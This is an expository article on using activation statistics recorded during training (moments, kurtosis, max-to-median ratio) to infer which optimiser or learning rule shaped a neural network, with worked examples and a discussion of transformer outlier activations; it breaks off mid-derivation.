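# Using hidden-unit statistics recorded during training to characterise how a neural network learned

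## Hidden units, optimisers and what a training record contains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and most people who train networks track only the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Between input and output, the network also computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers, which change as the weights change. Researchers can record these numbers at intervals during training and summarise each layer's numbers with a few statistics. Changes in these statistics over the run may show which procedure changed the weights, whether training is going well, and when the network's internal structure settled.

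### A small network

A hidden unit, also called a neuron, is one coordinate of a layer between a network's input and output. In a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights and adds the results to get its pre-activation. A nonlinear function turns the pre-activation into the activation, the number the unit produces for that input. This example uses the common ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

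Let the input be $x = (1, 2)$ and let the three units have weights $(1, 0.5)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. The pre-activations are 2, −1 and 1, so the activations are $h = (2, 0, 1)$. Units 1 and 3 are on for this input and unit 2 is off. With output weights $W = (1, 1, -0.5)$, the output is 1.5. If the right answer is 2, the error $e$ is 0.5 and the squared-error loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$, is 0.125.

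The gradient lists how fast the loss would change with each weight. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute it, multiplies the output error back through the output weights, so that each hidden unit gets a signal in proportion to its influence on the output. Unit 1 gets $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and unit 3 gets $0.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.25$. Unit 2 gets no signal because it is off. A gradient step then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, the loss for the same input falls to 0.0033. The step also changes the hidden activations to $(2.25, 0, 0.875)$ and the output to 2.08.

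Real networks are larger, and their gradients are computed from batches of examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one moment in training. To compare checkpoints fairly, researchers measure activations on the same set of inputs, called the probe set, at every checkpoint. A statistic's trajectory is the series of values it takes across checkpoints.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Because blocks add to the vector rather than replacing it, a large value that an early block puts into one coordinate stays there until a later block cancels it.

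### From gradients to weight changes

An optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. With $\theta$ for the weights, $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate,

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t .$$

The word "stochastic" refers to the random batch, which makes each gradient a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. Momentum smooths the noise by adding past gradients into a buffer $b$, with a factor $\rho$ (0.9, say) that lets old ones fade. The software library PyTorch uses the form

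$$b_t = \rho\, b_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, b_t .$$

Other code puts $\eta$ inside the momentum buffer. According to a reply in the forum thread *Learning rate applied twice for momentum when using SGD*, the two forms are equivalent while the learning rate is constant. When the rate changes, PyTorch's form rescales the whole step at once, whereas the other form keeps old gradients scaled by the old rate. Interpreting a trajectory around a drop in the learning rate therefore requires knowing which form the code used.

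Under SGD, a weight whose gradient is a hundred times larger moves a hundred times further. The optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced removes most of that difference. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2,$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

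The default settings are $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. The terms with hats correct for the fact that both averages start at zero. Multiplying every gradient by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the step stays the same apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, and $\eta$ alone roughly caps how far any weight can move per step. On the first step the ratio is the sign of the gradient, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. AdamW, long the default for language models, adds weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction of itself at every step. Newer optimisers often beat it in particular settings, but Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, finds none that does so regardless of model size, batch size and budget.

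SGD and Adam treat the weights as a long list. A layer's weights in fact form a matrix, with a row for each unit and a column for each input, and Shampoo, SOAP and Muon work on that matrix as a whole. The useful notion here is the singular value. Any matrix breaks down into pairs of directions, one on the input side and one on the output side, and a singular value measures how strongly the matrix links its pair. Consider the gradient

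$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 3 and 1. SGD changes the layer three times as much along one direction as along the other. Adam's first step keeps only the signs, which gives a matrix of four ones, with singular values 2 and 0, so the weaker direction drops out altogether. Muon's step is the identity matrix, which moves the layer equally far along both.

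For a matrix with the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon's update is $UV^\top$. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) explains that this keeps the directions and sets the singular values to one. In practice, Muon applies this step to a momentum buffer and approximates $UV^\top$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. The version described in PyTorch's *Muon* documentation uses five rounds by default.

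*Shampoo* (Gupta, Koren and Singer, 2018) depends on history through two matrices that it keeps for each weight matrix. One accumulates products of the gradient's rows, and the other accumulates products of its columns. Multiplying the gradient by inverse roots of these matrices damps the directions in which gradients have been large over many steps. For an $m \times n$ layer, the two matrices hold $m^2 + n^2$ numbers, whereas a full matrix over all pairs of weights would hold $m^2n^2$. *SOAP* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) uses Shampoo's two matrices only to choose a rotated set of coordinates, in which it runs Adam.

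On the example gradient, idealised forms of Shampoo and SOAP also take the identity matrix as their first step. Their later steps differ from Muon's because their matrices average over past gradients, whose directions need not match the current one. In the experiments of *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?*, the singular values of Muon's updates were almost exactly 1, while SOAP's had a spread of about 2 to 3 and Adam's had a spread of about 12.

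A training run labelled "Muon" also uses more than one optimiser. PyTorch's version of Muon accepts only the two-dimensional weight matrices of hidden layers, and leaves biases and embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) to a standard method such as AdamW. A statistic from the embedding layer of a "Muon" network therefore describes weights updated by that second method.

### Feedback alignment

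The optimisers above all use gradients from backpropagation. A learning rule is the whole procedure that changes the weights, including how error signals reach each layer. Backpropagation sends the error $e$ back through the transpose of the forward weights. Many neuroscientists doubt that a brain could do this, since each neuron would need exact information about the strengths of connections further along. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) used feedback alignment, which replaces the transpose with a fixed random matrix $B$. In a linear network with $h = W_0x$ and $y = Wh$, the first layer's weights change in proportion to $Be\,x^\top$, where backpropagation would use $W^\top e\,x^\top$. The output weights change as they do in backpropagation.

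The random signal $Be$ helps as long as it lies, on average, within 90 degrees of the signal from backpropagation. In the experiments of Lillicrap and colleagues, the angle started near 90 degrees and then shrank, though never to zero. It shrank because $B$ shapes the first layer's weights, these shape the hidden activations, and the activations push the output weights towards the transpose of $B$. On handwritten digits, the method reached a test error of 2.1 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for backpropagation. It performs worse as networks get deeper, according to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, although normalising each layer's outputs recovers much of the lost performance.

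The small network shows how the rules differ inside. Let $B = (0.8, -0.2, 0.6)$ and keep the learning rate at 0.1 throughout. After one step from the same start, the same input gives these values:

| Procedure | Hidden activations | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, 0, 1) | 1.50 | 0.1250 |
| SGD with backpropagation | (2.25, 0, 0.875) | 2.08 | 0.0033 |
| Adam with backpropagation | (2.3, 0, 0.7) | 2.25 | 0.0313 |
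| SGD with feedback alignment | (2.2, 0, 1.15) | 1.90 | 0.0048 |

Feedback alignment and backpropagation reach nearly the same loss, but Unit 3 falls under one and rises under the other because its random feedback weight and output weight have opposite signs.

### Why the final loss does not identify the method

Doubling the incoming weights of unit 1 and halving its output weight doubles its activation for every input but leaves the network's output exactly the same. Infinitely many networks can therefore have the same loss but different activations.

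The loss of a neural network has many low points. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimiser helps determine which one a run reaches, as well as how quickly it gets there. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) reports results consistent with this. It compares SGD with L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss, and finds that they reached qualitatively different solutions, even though they performed about equally on test data when training was stopped early to prevent overfitting.

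Language models trained with different optimisers can reach the same loss but differ in how much accuracy they keep when their weights and activations are rounded. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same design with six optimisers and compared them at the same validation loss, which was 2.75 for models with 760 million parameters. At that point the models also did about equally well on benchmark questions. The researchers then rounded the weights and the inputs of the linear layers to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. After rounding, average accuracy was 59.3 per cent for the model trained with Shampoo and 46.2 per cent for the one trained with SOAP.

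Networks can solve the same task with different patterns of hidden activity. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started with a trained network of 64 hidden units that held three bits in memory, then moved its weights along directions that barely affect the output. The original network stored its eight memory states as eight fixed points of hidden activity, at the corners of a cube. After one series of these changes, the fixed points had disappeared and the hidden activity kept drifting within eight separate regions, while the outputs stayed correct. Every network in the comparison solved the task with accuracy above 0.999.

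The most unusual networks in that result, however, came from walks that the researchers steered towards difference. When they trained ten networks independently in the ordinary way, all ten had activations fairly similar to the original's by a standard measure. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also cites evidence that large models from different random starts, and sometimes with different architectures or data, tend to arrive at similar internal representations. Networks with equal loss can therefore, but need not, differ greatly in their internal representations. Only experiments can show whether two real training methods affect a given statistic differently.

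### What each kind of record holds

A loss record has one number per step and does not show what happens inside the network. A weight record is a series of checkpoints, from which a researcher can later compute activations on any probe set, but only for the saved steps. Activations recorded during the run can cover the steps between checkpoints, but the researcher must choose the probe set in advance and in general cannot rebuild the weights from the activations. Activations also depend on the inputs, so a unit that is off on every probe input may be active on others.

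Gradients are more direct evidence of the optimiser than activations are. Given the gradient and the weights before and after a step, one can test whether the weight change is proportional to the gradient, as plain SGD requires. Often this test is unnecessary, because PyTorch can save the optimiser state alongside a checkpoint. That state contains the momentum buffers, learning rate and weight decay, and its contents differ between optimisers. Inference from activations matters when such files are missing, when the settings cannot answer the question, such as when a layer stopped changing, and in neuroscience, where no settings file exists. Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) had the brain in mind in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, where they compared weights, activations and the sensitivity of each layer's output to its input as separate sources of evidence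 about an unknown learning rule.

### Two directions of inference

Most experiments run forward, from a known training method to its effect on the statistics. The researcher fixes the architecture and the data, changes the optimiser, and measures what happens to the activations, as Vlassis and colleagues did. Nayebi and colleagues worked backward, from the statistics to a method that the classifier had to guess. In probability terms,

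$$P(\text{method} \mid \text{statistics}) \;\propto\; P(\text{statistics} \mid \text{method}) \times P(\text{method}).$$

Forward experiments estimate the first factor on the right. The backward inference also requires a list of candidate methods and some idea of how common each one is. It cannot identify a method that is not on the list.

Even when a training method clearly affects a statistic, the statistic may be useless for identifying the method if other factors have the same effect. Vlassis and colleagues measured the max-to-median ratio, the largest absolute activation in a layer divided by the median one. Muon gave the lowest ratios, but a higher learning rate raised the ratio under every optimiser they tried, so a single high reading could come from the choice of optimiser or from an aggressive learning rate. To separate the two, an investigator needs experiments that vary the learning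 rate, batch size, architecture and random seed along with the method, or a statistic that depends on the method and little else.

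## Turning activations into a time series for each layer

At each recording, a layer with $d$ hidden units yields a table $X$, with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each unit. (In a transformer, every token position adds a row.) The researcher condenses this table into one number, and the numbers from successive recordings form the layer's trajectory. These numbers depend partly on which inputs the researcher chooses, where in the layer and when they record, and the order in which they average.

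### Choosing what to record

Using the current training batch as input takes the least extra computation, because the training step computes its activations anyway. But every batch holds different examples, so the statistic would vary even if the weights stayed the same, and a change in the data partway through the run can look like a change in the network. A fixed probe set avoids both problems but needs extra passes through the network. The set can be small, as in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010), which used 300 test examples. Nayebi and colleagues used whole validation sets, including the 50,000 images for ImageNet, a collection of photographs. With a probe set of any size, the network should run in test mode, because components such as dropout, which silences random units during training, alter the activations.

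The place where a researcher records values matters because one layer contains several sets of numbers. The small network described earlier had pre-activations of 2, −1 and 1, with a mean of 0.67, but activations of 2, 0 and 1, with a mean of 1. In a transformer, a researcher can also read the residual stream between blocks. An effect may be much easier to see in one of these places than in another. Peng, Zheng and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Activation Functions*, modified the nonlinear function in OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. This clearly changed the distribution of activations just after that function, but the distribution in the residual stream stayed broadly similar.

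Nayebi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and computed the statistics afterwards, which gave 21 points for a run of 100 epochs. Computing them at every step would have taken too much computation. On ImageNet with batches of 256, however, five epochs are about 24,000 steps, so a swing that lasts a few hundred steps can fall between two points. Because activations often change fastest at the start, it makes sense to record more often then and less often later.

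The order of averaging makes no difference to a plain mean, but it can reverse the conclusion drawn from other statistics. Suppose a layer has four units and the probe set has four inputs. Each unit has an activation of 10 on one input and 1 on the other three, and a different unit is large on each input. Averaging over inputs first gives all four units the same typical size, so the layer looks even, although on each input one unit is ten times as large as the rest. Averaging over inputs first therefore picks out units that are large on most inputs, which is what "outlier unit" means. Computing the statistic separately for each input also picks out units that are large only occasionally.

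For example, at step 1,000 the program pauses training and passes the 300 probe inputs through the network. The output of the third block has 768 coordinates, so the inputs produce a table of 300 by 768 numbers. The program computes the typical size of each coordinate over the inputs, then computes one statistic over the 768 sizes and stores it with the step and the block. Training then resumes. With six blocks and 200 recordings, the run produces 1,200 numbers per statistic.

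### Moments, norms and quantiles

For a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the mean and variance are

$$\mu = \frac1m\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac1m\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 .$$

The list may hold the activations of all units for one input, the typical sizes of the units over many inputs, or every entry of the table. The variance measures spread. Skew and centred kurtosis use the third and fourth powers of the same deviations:

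$$\text{skew} = \frac{\frac1m\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^3}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{centred kurtosis} = \frac{\frac1m\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}.$$

Skew is positive when the longer tail lies above the mean. Kurtosis grows when a few extreme values dominate, because the fourth power magnifies them. The norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$, is the length of the list treated as a vector. A quantile is the value below which a given fraction of the list falls, which is half for the median and three quarters for the third quartile. Nayebi and colleagues computed seven of these statistics (norm, mean, variance, skew, kurtosis, median and third quartile) for the raw activations, their absolute values and their squares. They then dropped any statistic that diverged in any of their runs.

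All of these take little computation. Moments need only running sums, so the number of operations grows with $nd$, the number of entries in the table. Quantiles need some sorting, but they never compare one unit with another. A covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of units and takes about $nd^2$ operations to compute. For a layer of 4,096 units, it has 16.8 million entries, or 67 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing these matrices for 32 layers at 1,000 recordings would take about 2.1 terabytes, compared with 128 kilobytes for one number per layer and time. A program can avoid this storage by summarising each matrix at once and discarding it, but it still has to do the arithmetic. The covariance matrix shows how units vary together, which the activation spectrum requires and simple moments leave out.

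### Different quantities called kurtosis

Two papers can both report "activation kurtosis" and mean different things. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, average over inputs first. For each unit $j$ they compute the root mean square of its activations, $s_j$, and then compare the units:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n X_{ij}^2}, \qquad \text{Kurt}(X) = \frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

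This uncentred kurtosis is 1 when all units have the same typical size and approaches $d$ when one unit is much larger than the others. The formula doesn't subtract a mean, but subtracting each unit's own mean over the inputs made no qualitative difference in the experiments of He and colleagues.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, use the centred version. For each layer and token position, they subtract the mean over the units and compute the kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values. They then average over layers, keeping the first token of a text separate from the others. This separation matters because the average in their standard model with 1.4 billion parameters was 1,656.5 for the first token and 351.9 for the rest. Pooling all tokens would also make the figure depend on text length, since short texts contain proportionally more first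 tokens.

Some papers subtract 3 from kurtosis so that a normal distribution scores zero, and *KurTail* (2025) calls the result "excess" kurtosis. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, tracked excess kurtosis during training over whole arrays of activations and over blocks of 16 by 16 numbers. They used blocks because the 4-bit number format in their study scales small groups of values separately. Models with linear attention, a substitute for standard attention that needs less computation, had less extreme values over whole arrays, but some of their blocks still had high kurtosis.

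He and colleagues also use a more direct measure, the max-to-median ratio, which they compute for each input separately and then usually average over inputs. The ratio is at least 1 and has no upper limit. It does not change when a normalisation step rescales each input's whole vector, but their kurtosis can, because inputs with long vectors weigh more in each $s_j$. The two measures still correlated strongly in their experiments.

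### One input, four units

Suppose that a layer has four units and that a single input produces the activations $(10, 1, 1, 1)$. With one input, $s_j$ is just the absolute activation, so the uncentred kurtosis is

$$\frac{(10^4+1+1+1)/4}{\big((10^2+1+1+1)/4\big)^2} = \frac{2500.75}{663.06} = 3.77,$$

out of a possible 4. For the centred version, the mean is 3.25 and the deviations are 6.75 and three times −2.25, which gives $538.2/230.7 = 2.33$. The excess kurtosis is −0.67. The max-to-median ratio is 10.

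The maximum centred kurtosis of $d$ numbers is $d - 2 + 1/(d-1)$. For four numbers this is 2.33, which is below the normal distribution's 3, while for a layer of 768 units it is about 766. Kurtosis values from layers of very different widths are therefore hard to compare, whichever version of kurtosis a paper uses.

Now rotate the vector, which changes its coordinates but not its length:

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}10\\1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6.5\\4.5\\4.5\\4.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

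After the rotation, the squared activations still add up to 103, but the uncentred kurtosis drops to 1.14 and the max-to-median ratio to 1.44. The matrix $X^\top X$ holds the product of every pair of activations, and the squares of its entries add up to $103^2$ both before and after the rotation. The diagonal's share of that total falls from 94 to 28 per cent. He and colleagues point out that their kurtosis uses only the diagonal. For a single input, it equals $d$ times the diagonal's share, so a rotation can lower it by moving some of the total off the diagonal.

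The centred kurtosis stays at 2.33 only because the example is so simple that one value still stands above three equal ones. Rotating the vector to $(7.18, 7.18, 0, 0)$ would lower it to 1. Kaul and colleagues analyse a more realistic case, a long vector with one huge coordinate and normally distributed noise in every coordinate. Its centred kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. A rotation that spreads the huge coordinate evenly across the vector turns it into a shared offset, which centring removes, and the remaining noise has a kurtosis of 3.

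### Rescaling a unit

In the small network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its output weight left the output unchanged. The same trick works in any ReLU network and for any positive factor $c$, because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. A unit with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ (a constant added to the pre-activation) and outgoing weights $v$ therefore satisfies

$$v\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b) = \frac{v}{c}\,\text{ReLU}(c\,w\cdot x + c\,b).$$

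*Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines neuron-wise rescaling as a change that multiplies a unit's activations by $c$. The bias has to change along with the weights, or the unit would switch on for different inputs.

The table shows how the statistics of $(10, 1, 1, 1)$ change when all four units double, when only unit 2 grows tenfold, and when the vector rotates as above.

| Statistic | Start | All units × 2 | Unit 2 × 10 | Rotated |
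|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.25 | 6.50 | 5.50 | 5.00 |
| Variance | 15.19 | 60.75 | 20.25 | 0.75 |
| Skew | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Norm | 10.15 | 20.30 | 14.21 | 10.15 |
| Uncentred kurtosis | 3.77 | 3.77 | 1.96 | 1.14 |
| Centred kurtosis | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Max-to-median ratio | 10 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Skew, both kurtoses and the max-to-median ratio don't change when all units are rescaled by the same factor. The norm is the only statistic in the table that stays the same under every rotation. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix also stay the same. Rescaling a single unit can change every statistic in the table, but it doesn't change which inputs activate that unit.

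Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how badly this can affect methods that shrink a trained network by deleting the units whose activations vary least. Asiaee rescaled a network's units by random factors between 0.01 and 100, which left its outputs unchanged, and compared which units such a method kept in different rescaled versions. The selections overlapped by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random selections would overlap by about a third. Multiplying each unit's variance by the squared length of its outgoing weights raised the overlap to 1, because rescaling a unit by $c$ multiplies its variance by $c^2$ and the squared length of its outgoing weights by $1/c^2$.

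However, rescaling does affect training. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, started eight ReLU units with the same contribution to the output and varied only the balance between their incoming and outgoing weights. When every unit had the same balance, all eight learned the target feature and shared it equally. In another run, one unit started with large outgoing and small incoming weights, and the other seven started with the reverse. That unit learned the feature, and the others' contributions shrank to zero. Both networks ended with the same predictions.

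Activation size is a misleading guide to which units matter in that other run. Wang's formulas imply that the seven useless units end with incoming weight vectors about 32 times as long as the useful unit's, so their typical activations are also about 32 times as large. Their outgoing weights have shrunk to zero, but a record of activations doesn't show this. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) also notes that adding a unit with arbitrary incoming weights leaves a network's function unchanged if the unit's outgoing weights are zero. So none of the statistics in the table depends only on the network's function.

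Comparisons are safest between runs with the same architecture and initial weights, measured at the same place on the same probe set. Their trajectories start from identical values, so any later difference arises during training. When initial scales differ, a gap in the mean or norm may reflect only that difference. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the difference between the squared sizes of a ReLU unit's outgoing and incoming weights stays constant, so an initial imbalance can persist throughout training. Kurtosis and the max-to-median ratio don't depend on the layer's overall scale, but they do depend on the relative scales of its units. For ReLU layers, a researcher who also saves the length of each unit's outgoing weight vector can apply Asiaee's correction.

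A statistic that is sensitive to rotation can be useful. In many transformers, one can rotate the residual stream and cancel the rotation in the surrounding weights. He et al. discuss QuaRot, which does this to trained models so that they lose less accuracy when their numbers are rounded. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, so a statistic that predicts the lost accuracy has to depend on the coordinates. The Adam optimiser also treats each weight separately, so a statistic that ignores the choice of coordinates could miss its effects.

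### Saturated layers in 2010

Recording activations during training is an old idea. Glorot and Bengio tracked the mean and standard deviation of each layer's activations during training to find out why ordinary gradient descent did so badly on networks with many layers. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each to recognise shapes in small generated images, using SGD with batches of ten.

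Glorot and Bengio's first networks used sigmoid units, which output values between 0 and 1. Very early in training, the mean activation of the top hidden layer fell almost to 0, while the means of the other layers stayed above 0.5. The sigmoid function is nearly flat where its output is close to 0, so hardly any gradient passes back through a unit in that state, which is called saturation, and the layers below learn very slowly. The top layer began to recover around epoch 100 in a network with four hidden layers, but never recovered in one with five. The layer means showed which layer was slowing the others, while a loss curve would have shown only a plateau.

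Glorot and Bengio suggested that this happens because the lower layers at first compute a random function of the image, which makes the top hidden layer's activations of little use for the task. The output layer can initially do better by relying on its biases, so the gradient reduces the influence of the hidden units by pushing their activations towards 0. An activation of 0 is at the saturated end of a sigmoid unit's range, but in the middle of the hyperbolic tangent's range of −1 to 1, where gradients pass easily.

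Networks with hyperbolic tangent units did not have that problem, but their layers saturated one after another, from the first layer upwards. Glorot and Bengio could not explain why. They tracked the saturation by plotting the standard deviation and 98th percentile of each layer's activations. The mean would not have shown it, because a layer with half its activations near −1 and half near 1 has a mean of about 0, just like a layer that is barely active. With softsign, a similar function that flattens out more gradually, the layers saturated less and changed together.

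The paper also proposed an initialisation that keeps the variance of activations and gradients roughly equal across layers, and training converged substantially faster with it. Every experiment used SGD, so these differences in the trajectories came from the activation function and the initial weights.

### A mean that overshoots

Peng and colleagues found a large difference between two networks in the simplest statistic. In their main experiment, a "teacher" network with fixed weights produced target outputs, and two "student" networks of the same architecture learned to match them. The students had the same initial weights, data and optimiser settings. One used ReLU, as the teacher did. The other subtracted 0.230, the average ReLU output at the start of training, from every ReLU output. At that point the pre-activations are roughly normal with variance 1/3, so the mean of the ReLU is $1/\sqrt{6\pi}$.

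At intervals during training, the researchers averaged the residual stream over its coordinates and then over the inputs. This mean changed smoothly in the shifted student, but in the plain ReLU student it overshot around step 100, while the loss was falling fast, and then came back. The shifted student learned more slowly at first but ended with a lower loss, even though the plain student used the same nonlinear function as the teacher. The overshoot appeared in most of the network's 20 blocks, so it did not depend on which layer was chosen.

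A simplified version of the network suggests that the early speed comes from a direction shared by all units. The units share this direction because ReLU outputs are never negative, and the loss responds most strongly to weight changes along it. For a layer of 200 uncorrelated ReLU units, Peng and colleagues' formula gives a loss about 94 times as curved in that direction as in any other. Subtracting the mean removes this excess curvature. The researchers have not fully explained what causes the overshoot, and the simplified calculation concerns the loss rather than the residual stream.

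The contrast also appeared in a larger model, the image transformer ViT-Base, which Peng and colleagues trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet with and without a step that subtracts each layer's current mean activation. Both trajectories were noisy, but the overshoot was much smaller with the subtraction. They then ran a fixed set of inputs through public checkpoints of three language models (Pythia-410M, OLMo-2-1B and Amber-7B). Some blocks in each model overshot, at different times and in different directions. This evidence is weaker because the researchers showed selected blocks and the public models have no shifted counterparts for comparison. Even in the controlled experiment, both students used the same optimiser, so an overshoot in an unfamiliar run does not indicate a particular optimiser unless the nonlinear function is known.

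## Very large activations under Adam, SGD and newer optimisers

In many trained transformers, a few hidden units have activations tens to thousands of times larger than those of the rest of their layer. Engineers first studied them because they interfere with low-precision arithmetic. One huge value forces coarser rounding of the values scaled with it, so many ordinary values round to zero. The size of these activations is also evidence about how a network learned, because it depends partly on the optimiser. It also depends on the architecture, the learning rate and the task, so the optimiser's effect is hard to isolate.

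### Outlier units and massive activations

In a transformer's residual stream, an outlier unit is a coordinate with unusually large activations at nearly every token. A massive activation is an extreme value in one coordinate at one token, usually the first in the text.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found both massive activations and coordinates that are unusually large across most tokens in widely used open models. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinates 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000 at the first token, and coordinate 1423 is also unusually large at most other tokens. Qwen3-Next, a related model with a modified attention mechanism, has no massive activations. The largest value in its residual stream is only 38.5, but coordinate 1572 still exceeds all the others across tokens.

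Massive activations are closely linked to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. Each attention head computes a weighted average over the current token and the earlier ones, and a function called softmax makes the weights add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant to a head, the weight has to go somewhere, and the first token is the only one available from every position. Kaul and colleagues tested a variant, softmax-1, that lets the weights add up to less than 1. They also tested OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that works in rotated coordinates. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, the two changes affected different tokens:

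| Training method | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax, Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Softmax-1, Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| Standard softmax, OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| Softmax-1, OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Kaul and colleagues conclude that the two phenomena are unrelated and need separate remedies. Their results for a Llama 2-style model complicate this conclusion, because OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis at tokens other than the first almost unchanged (169.5, compared with 170.0 for Adam). It fell to 6.9 only when they also used softmax-1. Whatever the reason, someone reading a record that pools the first token with the rest could mistake a change in attention for a change in the optimiser.

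Which units are outliers can also change during training. Dong and colleagues saw spikes move from one coordinate to another between about steps 400 and 5,400, and then settle in a small fixed set. A researcher who picks the outlier units from the final checkpoint and tracks only those back through training would miss the early spikes.

### The same model with Adam, RMSProp and SGD

Kaul and colleagues trained 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models with several optimisers to find out whether the optimiser matters. RMSProp resembles Adam but keeps only the running average of the squared gradient. All the models used softmax-1 and a normalisation step with a single learned scale. The table also gives perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 25 corresponds to a uniform choice among 25 tokens.

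| Optimiser | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

The network trained with plain SGD had essentially no outlier units, with a kurtosis close to the normal distribution's 3. It also learned worst, so SGD may have avoided outliers only by learning less. SGD with momentum is evidence against this, since it produced the best perplexity in the table with a kurtosis of only 5.0. The comparison is uneven, because both SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. However, the extra training probably doesn't explain their low kurtosis, since outliers tend to grow over a run.

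He and colleagues made a fairer comparison on a task where SGD keeps pace with Adam. They trained a six-layer network of width 1,024 to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, for 200 epochs with each optimiser. Training accuracy rose at a similar speed, yet Adam gave higher kurtosis than SGD both with and without normalisation layers. In the normalised network, kurtosis fell during training with SGD. The result is better evidence that the optimiser itself affects kurtosis, although the effect was smaller than in language models. Under Adam, kurtosis peaked at around 40 in individual layers, and outliers appeared in the residual stream only after they removed the correlations between the input pixels.

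The task also affects when outliers are visible. In an image transformer that He and colleagues trained with AdamW, kurtosis averaged over the layers peaked at about 20 and then fell sharply. The final checkpoint alone would have suggested that few outliers had ever formed, even with a form of Adam.

### Why Adam could favour single units

Rotating the residual stream need not change what a transformer computes, so it is surprising that large values gather in single coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined why this happens. A basis is a choice of axes, and it is privileged if something about the network or its training makes those axes special. According to Kaul and colleagues, the paper ruled out limited numerical precision as the cause, still found outliers after removing the learned parameters of the normalisation layers,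 and found fewer after applying random rotations. Elhage and colleagues thought Adam was the likely cause.

Adam is a plausible cause because its steps depend on the choice of axes. Suppose that $Q$ is a rotation and $g$ is a gradient. In the rotated coordinates the gradient is $Qg$, and SGD takes the step $-\eta Qg$. Rotating back gives

$$Q^\top(-\eta Qg) = -\eta g,$$

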